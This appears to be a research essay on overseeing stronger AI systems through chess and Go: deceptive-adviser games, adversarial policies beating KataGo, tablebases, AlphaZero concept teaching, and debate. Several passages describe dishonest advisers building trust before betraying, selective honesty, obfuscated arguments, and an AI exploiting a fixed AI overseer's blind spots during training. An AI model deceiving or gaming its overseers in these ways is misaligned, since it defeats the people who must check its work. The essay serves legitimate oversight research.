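| Opponent | a chess program, perhaps 1200–1300 on that scale | a program that Chess.com rated 1400, probably too generously |
| Advisers | up to about 1500–1600 on that scale | about 1900 |
| Time limit | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Result | player won | player lost |

The player in the first game concentrated on judging moves rather than advisers, and avoided risky positions. Judging a suggested move seemed much easier than finding one. But the player was 70 per cent confident that a dishonest adviser was the honest one. That adviser had been giving good advice to build trust before a later betrayal, but the computer opponent collapsed before the adviser had a chance to carry it out.

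The dishonest advisers also helped by accident. Zane recommended a queen move that looked strong. A dishonest adviser also thought it was strong, and so invented a worry that the queen might get trapped. The player chose another move, and an engine later showed that the worry was correct. Zane later recommended giving up a pawn to reach a winning ending, but the group found the idea too suspicious. So honest advice can fail because it looks like a trick, and a player may win despite having misjudged every adviser.

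In the second game, the player made the decisive mistake by capturing a rook on a dishonest adviser's recommendation. The player was already sure that this adviser was lying, and the honest adviser insisted that the capture was a terrible blunder, but the player was afraid of running out of time and took the rook immediately. The player didn't know that there were two liars and, once told, correctly named the other with 90 per cent confidence. Distrusting an adviser in general wasn't enough to make the player reject a particular move under time pressure.

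The player also misunderstood chess notation several times and made at least one move that nobody had recommended. People who commented on the game disagreed about whether these mistakes and the time limit had spoiled the test. One argued that both belonged in it, because people who ask AI systems for help with alignment research will also be confused, short of time and prone to basic errors, and preventing those errors is part of an honest adviser's job. It would also be a finding if the honest adviser didn't dare to pause the game and explain the notation for fear of looking suspicious.

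Another commenter replied that a novice who kept misreading the notation would have lost even with three honest advisers, and that nobody would put a complete beginner in charge of aligning an AI system. Zane said that the confusion about notation was unintended and that the short time limit was part of the design, though longer games would be more realistic.

Control games with three honest advisers would settle much of this. If novices lose just as often in those games, their losses come from the difficulty of using expert help rather than from deception. If they lose more often when two of the three advisers are liars, the difference measures the harm from deception, including any harm that confusion and haste make worse. In tablebase endings, an experimenter could also check whether each blunder came from a recommendation or from a misunderstanding.

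There were no control games, and one win in two games is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1 to 99 per cent. Zane noted that the dishonest advisers had seemed more effective in the second game, where the gap in skill was larger, but the notation problem alone could explain that. Zane later wrote that the project never got beyond those two games.

Some commenters suggested defeating the liars by having the advisers play out their recommendations against each other, with the player copying whoever won. A dishonest adviser could then win only by making good moves. Zane ruled this out because nobody can test an alignment plan on another planet before using it on Earth. But this ban is hard to enforce in chess, because advisers who argue about replies and counter-replies are already playing out part of a game. Chess is therefore an unusually favourable setting for debate,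 much more so than policy.

In *AI debate*, a follow-up published later that November, Willis (2023) wrote the arguments for both an honest and a dishonest adviser. One reader questioned the two advisers at length about a position and trusted the dishonest one with 75 per cent confidence. An engine rated the dishonest adviser's move two pawns worse than equal and the honest adviser's move two pawns better than equal. The reader had prepared logical traps for the advisers, but they all concerned the wrong reply. Another reader leaned towards the honest adviser because the dishonest one had ignored an obvious capture.

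In a second position, a reader rated 2100 preferred the weaker move and called the honest adviser's objection to it "total nonsense". Willis conceded that the two moves were too close in strength for a good test. Some readers also had clues that a real overseer would lack. One guessed the right move partly because it looked like something a computer would find.

Larger experiments have used written questions instead of chess. Zhang and colleagues summarise three studies from 2023 and 2024 with human and AI judges. Judges were more accurate when two advisers argued for opposite answers than when a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. When the single adviser was human, many of the judges' errors happened because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent can point out that evidence, so adversarial pressure can help an overseer if the advisers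 are the ones under pressure. However, Engels and colleagues note that this kind of debate assumes both sides really argue against each other.

*LLM Wardens (2026)* studies another way to add a second source of advice, both in simulations and with human participants. A language model monitors a person's conversation with a possibly misaligned model and can privately advise the person after each turn. It can't block the other model's messages, so the person still has to decide which model to believe.

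Human advisers can also profit from being honest selectively. Seven psychological experiments studied advisers competing for a client. Advisers who told the truth when the client favoured them and lied when the client favoured their rival gained more influence than honest advisers. A client who judged them by how often they told the truth would have missed the pattern in their lies.

### Strong on average, weak against a trained opponent

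Counting to 21 shows how far average and worst-case performance can diverge. A player who moves first might follow the winning rule everywhere except at 13, adding 1 there instead of 3. If the player also adds 1 when facing 16, an opponent who moves at random loses 63 games in 64. An opponent who knows about the mistake at 13 replies to 11 with 13 and wins every game.

Game theorists measure this weakness as exploitability. If v is the minimax value of the game and u(σ, π) is what an opponent using strategy σ wins on average against a player using strategy π, then

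exploitability of π = max over σ of u(σ, π) − v

A player's exploitability is how much better the best possible opponent does against that player than against perfect play. In a small game, an experimenter can calculate it exactly by fixing the player's moves and working backwards through the opponent's choices. Nobody can do this for a game as large as Go, but any opponent that beats the player more often than perfect play would allow puts a lower limit on the player's exploitability.

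Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found such opponents for KataGo by training programs to beat a fixed copy of it, with less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The best program won more than 97 per cent of its games when KataGo searched enough positions to outplay any human. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million positions before each move, which takes over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware.

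The programs that beat KataGo lose to human amateurs, a pattern that ordinary ratings can't describe. A 97 per cent win rate against KataGo would put the program trained to beat it about 600 points above KataGo, but the program's losses to amateurs would put it far below. The ratings that Engels and colleagues used for oversight have the same limitation, so an overseer with much greater general ability might still fail to handle a weaker system that has learned the overseer's particular mistakes.

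KataGo's win estimates gave no useful warning. In the games it lost, it typically put its chance of winning above 99 per cent until close to the end, often until one move before the loss became clear. Because KataGo was so strong against ordinary opponents, its developers and users had little reason to look for the weakness.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was by KataGo's developer, who had added positions from the known attacks to its training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender trained against each other. For the third, they built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, to see whether the original design caused the vulnerability.

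| Defence | Result against a newly trained opponent | Positions searched per move by the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known attack positions, end of 2023 | lost 91% | 512 |
| The same defence with more training, May 2024 | lost 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | lost 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | lost 42% to a different opponent | 65,536 |
| Different kind of neural network | lost 78% | 65,536 |

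The first two defences worked well against opponents that the defender had already met. After nine rounds, the defender lost only a few per cent of its games to them. New opponents still won, mostly with variations on a strategy that beginners can easily learn to counter. The opponent that won 81 per cent of its games was trained with less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the defender.

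The defences did make attacks harder. That same opponent's success rate fell to 4 per cent when the defender searched 4,096 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely, but they had not achieved this by 2024.

Wang and colleagues argue that if people can't make a superhuman system reliable in a game as narrow as Go, doing so for open-ended work will probably be even harder. Go should favour the defender, since an attacker can only place stones or pass and the program has trained against an opponent from the start. But they acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

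The attackers could also query a frozen copy of KataGo as often as they liked and practise against it until they found a weakness, an advantage that a dishonest adviser may lack. An AI system can't do this to a human reviewer, who may also become more careful after a bad experience. It could do something much more similar if its overseer were a fixed AI model that graded its work throughout training. The Go results are therefore a more direct warning about AI overseers than about human ones.

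An overseer's accuracy on a fixed set of mistakes, even a very large set from a solved game, is an average over those mistakes. To learn about the worst case, researchers would have to train the adviser against the overseer, improve the overseer, and then train the adviser again. They could measure progress by how much training the adviser needs each time before the overseer starts approving bad moves.

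## Does knowing the right move help without knowing why?

Training an adviser against an overseer reveals which mistakes the overseer makes, and a natural remedy is to let the overseer study the right answers. Chess endings provide plenty of them. A tablebase gives the result of every move and the length of every win but no reasons, so the overseer has to work out what the good moves have in common.

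*can we solve chess one day* (2010) compares Ken Thompson's tables of five-piece chess endings to the "Book" of perfect proofs that the mathematician Paul Erdős liked to imagine. The tables contain the result of each position and the shortest route to it, which in some endings takes more than 100 perfect moves. Mathematicians prize the proofs in Erdős's Book because they show why a theorem is true, but the tables don't explain why the moves work.

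### An expert with unlimited access to the answers

John Roycroft described a small test of this kind of study in a 1988 paper. An endgame specialist played king and two bishops against king and knight, with a perfect database defending. Horwitz and Kling had thought the side with the knight could draw this ending. The specialist won eight games out of ten. After unlimited access to the database, the specialist won seven out of ten, and a transmission error made one of the other three void.

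Roycroft also calculated the number of moves that perfect play would have taken as a percentage of the number the specialist took. This rose from 38 to 51.4 per cent. For a position that perfect play wins in 50 moves, that would be a drop from about 132 moves to about 97.

The test was too small to show whether access to the database made wins more or less likely. The specialist won 80 per cent of games before and 78 per cent afterwards, excluding the void game. Eight wins in ten games are compatible with a true rate from about 44 to 97 per cent. Detecting a rise from 80 to 90 per cent with reasonable reliability would take about 200 games before the study and 200 after it.

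The faster wins are a better sign of learning, because each game adds many moves to the comparison. But only one person took part, and playing ten games against a perfect defender might have had the same effect without any study.

The sample is small, but the two failures suggest that the specialist remembered, or managed to generalise, much less than the database contained. The specialist could have looked up any position beforehand and still didn't win every valid game, whereas a beginner with the database open during play could have won from the same positions.

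### The human window

The International Masters Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day had met the same difficulty at a conference in Toronto in 1977. *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, by van Emden and Vellino, quotes an account by Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI. Thompson had computed all the positions with king and queen against king and rook, about four million of them. Chess masters can ordinarily win this ending with the queen against any human, but Berliner and Day failed to win it against Thompson's table, despite many attempts. They wanted to know the key ideas behind its defence, but Thompson couldn't tell them, because the program contained only positions and moves.

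Michie distinguished between understanding a procedure and being able to carry it out. Van Emden and Vellino apply this distinction to four ways of programming the same ending.

| Program | Can people understand it? | Can people carry it out? |
|---|---|---|
| The rules of chess and a search through every line of play | yes | no, there are too many lines |
| A series of short-term goals, with a small search for each | yes | yes |
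| Rules that match types of position to moves | yes, if the types make sense to people | yes |
| A table of every position | no | yes, by looking up each move |

Michie used the term "human window" for the overlap between what people can understand and what they can carry out. He wanted researchers to find out whether a given task has such a window and, if so, to write programs that stay inside it, so that a human expert could monitor them.

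Finding the window can be hard even in a very small ending. King and pawn against king has fewer than 200,000 positions, and when it is Black's turn in a lost position, White can usually win just by advancing the pawn. Yet *Chess Endgames and Neural Networks* (Haworth and Velliste, 1998) reports that programmers had found it remarkably difficult to write complete rules for this ending, and that they still missed some positions however many rules they added.

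Rules that a program derives from examples can also be as opaque as the table. In a 1983 thesis, Shapiro describes this as a drawback of earlier work and presents a more structured method. The method used examples from an expert and produced rules that people could understand and that correctly classified positions in a chess ending.

Michie cared about the window mainly because of work outside chess. In the 1970s the Dutch steel company Hoogovens put a computer in charge of a rolling mill, where a mistake in the speed of the rollers could cause a very expensive stoppage. The computer's performance was disappointing, so the company kept human operators to override it when they suspected a malfunction. The operators couldn't make sense of what the computer was doing, and were tempted to intervene when it was working well. After they learned to stand back, they failed to intervene when they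 should have.

Michie concluded that the mill's program needed what he called a conceptual interface, which would let operators follow its behaviour in terms of goals and ideas. The episode is consistent with his conclusion but doesn't test it, because there was no second mill where operators had such an interface. The operators at the first mill may also have had too little time to react, however well they understood the program. In *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, Michie defined an expert system as a source of both advice and explanation.

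### Slower wins that people can learn

Matej Guid and colleagues made a tablebase easier to learn from by not insisting on the fastest win. They studied the endgame of king, bishop and knight against king, which perfect play wins in at most 33 moves. The attacker can force mate only in a corner of the bishop's colour, so the hard part is driving the defending king there. Guid and colleagues used the tablebase to derive intermediate goals that a player can recognise on the board and reach by looking a few moves ahead, and they accepted moves that served these goals even when the table contained a quicker win.

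A researcher can then use the same table to grade the plan, by following it from every winning position and counting how often it fails to win. The rule for counting to 21 wins from all 17 winning totals. The researcher can also measure how many extra moves a simple plan needs to win. If perfect play takes 20 moves and the plan takes 28, the player still wins, but eight moves later.

In other work, choosing a method that people understand may have more serious consequences. A software company that accepts only designs its reviewers can follow may end up with slower programs than its AI system could have written. A laboratory with a similar rule might miss a discovery. Neither would know how much it had lost, whereas Guid and colleagues could count the extra moves.

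### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Full chess has no table from which to derive a plan, but some programs play it far better than people do. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach some of what AlphaZero had learned to four of the world's best players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

They first searched AlphaZero's neural network for patterns of internal activity that accompanied its plans. They kept a pattern only if another AI program could learn from examples of it, and if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. They treated each remaining pattern as a concept and used positions that showed it strongly as puzzles for the grandmasters.

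Each grandmaster first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and some of the continuations it had calculated, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues give the scores as percentages, which correspond to the following numbers of puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Matched AlphaZero's move before | Matched AlphaZero's move after |
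|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the four grandmasters matched AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying its lines and in 24 of 52 afterwards. All four improved, one of them by only one puzzle. There was no control group of grandmasters who solved both sets without studying the lines, so practice or an easier second set could account for part of the gain. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty. They also noticed that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles and then chose a different one.

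One concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king's position, then retreated it to the same square. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the idea "clever" and explained what the pawn move changed. The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles at first, and two of four new ones later.

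The puzzles failed to teach another concept, giving up material to gain space. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but rejected its move in a later one because the opponent could then try to keep an extra pawn. AlphaZero's calculations showed that the rook defending the pawn would be badly placed.

The study counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. AlphaZero is superhuman but fallible, and no tablebase covers positions like these, so a grandmaster could in principle have found a better move and been marked wrong. This matters more for oversight than for chess lessons, because a person who learns from an adviser's choices will come to agree with that adviser more often, whether the choices are good or subtly bad. To show that an overseer had learned to check an adviser, the experimenters would have to mix in bad recommendations and see whether the overseer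 rejected them.

### Putting an engine's moves into words

The grandmasters received lines of moves and had to work out the reasons themselves, which few other overseers could do. Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, had a language model explain the moves instead. They used Stockfish to solve tens of thousands of chess puzzles, then gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash each solution along with hints such as the tactical theme. They told it to reason towards the solution in 4 to 10 sentences, as if it didn't already know the answer, and never to reveal that it had been given it.

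Tang and colleagues used the resulting explanations to train a small language model that could solve almost no puzzles beforehand. They then trained it further by rewarding it whenever its move matched Stockfish's.

| Model | All 900 test puzzles solved | The 100 expert puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote the explanations | 40.8% | 19% |
| Small model after learning from the explanations | 40.9% | 26% |
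| Small model after further training with rewards | 48.1% | 22% |

In a smaller trial with 8,000 puzzles, the trained model solved 20.1 per cent of the test puzzles when the explanations used the pretence of discovery and 16.3 per cent when they didn't. So a weaker model could learn something from the explanations and apply it to new positions.

But the test covered only the first move of each solution. Tang and colleagues treat that move as a sign of how good the reasoning was, and they suspect that the explanations don't capture the real logic of harder puzzles. The drop from 26 to 22 per cent on expert puzzles is too small to support that suspicion on its own, but they also found that training on the hardest puzzles gave the worst results, which fits it.

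### Whether the reasons are the true ones

An adviser might recommend a knight move "because it attacks the queen". That may be false, which an overseer can see by looking at the board. It may be true but not the reason the move wins, because the queen can step away and the move wins by opening a line for a rook. Or the attack may be why the move wins, but the adviser recommended it only to build trust before a later betrayal.

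In a solved ending, an experimenter can test whether the attack matters by putting the queen on another square and looking up whether the knight move still wins. Schut and colleagues used a similar comparison to explain the bishop move. In one continuation, White gives up the queen and stands better if the provoked pawn move has been played, but is losing if it hasn't. This supports the claim that the pawn move matters, though it relies on strong analysis rather than exact values.

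Testing why the system chose the move requires evidence from inside it. Schut and colleagues gathered such evidence for chess themes that people had already named and labelled. When they strengthened the pattern in AlphaZero's network that matched a theme, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on that theme, especially if the match was close. The pattern therefore affected AlphaZero's choices. But this doesn't show that a grandmaster's description of a new concept captures what AlphaZero computes.

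Tang and colleagues' explanations can't be true accounts of how Stockfish chose its moves. Stockfish compared many continuations and scored the resulting positions, while Gemini was given the winning line and wrote plausible reasoning that led to it. The explanations may still describe the position correctly. That is usually enough for a chess student, but an overseer worried about an adviser's motives also needs to know why the adviser chose the move.

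The method also carries a risk for oversight, because a model that can write natural-sounding reasoning toward any answer it is given might do so for a wrong one. Researchers could test this in tablebase endings by giving the model a blunder as the solution and counting how often an overseer accepts the explanation. The trained model's words may also not match its moves, as happened with one of Dionisopoulos and colleagues' models.

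### The size of a complete reason

To prove that a move wins, an adviser has to answer every reply the opponent could make, then every reply to those answers, and so on until the game ends. The result is a tree. If the winner makes n moves and the opponent always has b replies, the number of separate lines through the tree is

b^(n−1)

In counting to 21, a player who starts at 0 makes five moves, and the opponent has four possible replies to each of the first four, so there are 4⁴ = 256 lines of play. A reader who knows the rule can confirm it by checking that the player can reach the next target after every reply to 1, 6, 11 and 16, which takes 16 small sums.

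If a chess win takes 20 moves and the opponent has three replies each time, there are 3¹⁹ lines, or about 1.2 billion. Many of them reach the same positions, so a proof that covers each position only once would be much shorter. But that proof would be a piece of the tablebase, with all the drawbacks that Roycroft's specialist faced. An overseer would prefer something like the rule for counting to 21, but nobody knows whether every ending has such a rule.

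Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. An ordinary chessboard has a fixed size, so theorists consider boards n squares wide, with more pieces as n grows. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding who wins from a given position on such boards is EXPTIME-complete. This means that a computer can solve the problem in exponential time, and that the problem is at least as hard as any other that can be solved in exponential time. Some of those problems have been proved, without relying on any unproved assumption, to need more than polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n), so chess on these boards must need more than that too.

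It concerns the work of finding the answer, but a proof that was hard to find can be easy to check. The class NP consists of problems in which every "yes" has a short proof, meaning one of polynomial length that a computer can check in polynomial time. If chess on boards of any size belonged to NP, every winning position would have a short proof, though perhaps one that looks nothing like a tree of moves. NP and EXPTIME would then be the same class. Most theorists believe that the two classes differ, which would mean that some chess wins have no short proof, but nobody has proved that they do.

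If the conjecture is right, an honest adviser who knew the value of every position could not always give an overseer a proof short enough to read. A particular position on a huge board may still have a simple proof. Neither the theorem nor the conjecture applies directly to the 8×8 board, where one finite table would give the value of every position.

### Debate and a single line of play

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for an overseer to judge an answer without the complete proof. Two AI systems take turns making short statements in defence of different answers, and each tries to convince the overseer.

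They used Go to explain why this might work. An amateur can't evaluate a professional's move directly but can see who won once two strong players have finished the game. The value of the move depends on the whole tree of possible games, and the amateur sees only one line. That line is good evidence because either player would have left it for a better move. In the chess example above, a debate would follow one line of 20 moves instead of 1.2 billion lines.

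Irving and colleagues expressed the advantage in terms of complexity classes, for a judge who can do only a polynomial amount of checking.

| Help available to the judge | Questions the judge can settle in theory |
|---|---|
| None | those in P, which a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| One adviser, who offers a proof | those in NP |
| Two advisers, who debate | those in PSPACE |

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes Hex on boards of any size, because a game lasts at most as many moves as the board has cells. It also includes chess on boards of any size if the rules declare a draw after a polynomial number of moves. Without such a limit, some wins may take exponentially many moves, too many for the debaters to play out. Theorists believe that unlimited chess lies outside PSPACE, but nobody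 has proved it.

The result assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge correctly assesses the final statement. Reasonably good play isn't enough, because a line of play can mislead the judge whenever a player misses the best move. The agents in Kong and colleagues' Connect Four games often missed it.

Debaters who argue in words can also exploit a difficulty that doesn't arise in Go. Suppose a dishonest debater makes a 1,000-step argument with one wrong step. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the faulty step, and a judge who hears no specific objection may accept the argument. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem in 2020 and called such arguments obfuscated. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, adding a critic helped some judges and not others.

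Even a successful debate may leave the amateur judge without much understanding. The judge learns which player won and sees one way the loser's plan fails. That can be enough to accept or reject a move, but the judge may need another debate to evaluate the next one.

### Reasons for proofs, programs and policies

Like the full tree of replies, a mathematical proof covers every case, but it is usually much shorter because a single general step can cover infinitely many cases. A person can check the steps one at a time, or a proof assistant can check them automatically. A mathematician who accepts a very long machine-checked proof is in much the same position as Roycroft's specialist. The mathematician can be certain that the theorem is true but may be no better at proving the next one.

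In programming, the easiest reasons to check are often reasons to reject something. Suppose an AI system has rewritten an online shop's payment program, and a reviewer finds one order for which it charges the customer twice. Anybody can repeat the order and see the fault. This failing test doesn't show the cause, but it gives the programmer a place to start looking. Showing that a chess move is a blunder is usually harder, because the critic has to show that the opponent's best reply works against every defence.

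There is no equally short reason to accept the program, because tests cover only some of the inputs it may receive. An explanation of the design can help by showing which cases are alike and which might need their own test. For example, a reviewer who knows that the program handles refunds separately will know to test refunds.

A policy argument is less certain than a proof and more complicated than a failing test. An adviser might argue that an AI model should have three months of outside testing before release, because testers have often found serious faults, companies can fix these faults in time, and fixing them will prevent accidents. Officials can look for evidence on each claim, but some doubt will remain. If an argument needs five independent claims to be true and each is 90 per cent likely, the chance that all five are true is only 59 per cent.

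New information can also overturn a policy argument without showing that any part of it was false. Officials might confirm everything the adviser said and then learn that the rule would lead companies to release their models from countries with no testing. New information can't overturn a valid proof. An opposing adviser could bring up the other countries in a debate, which is a good reason to have one. But officials would still have to decide how much the new point mattered, and the advisers couldn't settle that by playing to the end, as they could in a chess game.

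An adviser can make part of such an argument easier to check by saying in advance what would count against it. If the case for testing assumes that testers will find serious faults in at least one model in five, officials can count how many of the first 20 models have them. Finding none would be strong evidence against the assumption, since this would happen only about 1 per cent of the time if the assumption were true and the models were independent. If four models had serious faults, that would support the assumption, but officials would still not know whether the faults would have caused accidents or whether a different rule would have worked better.
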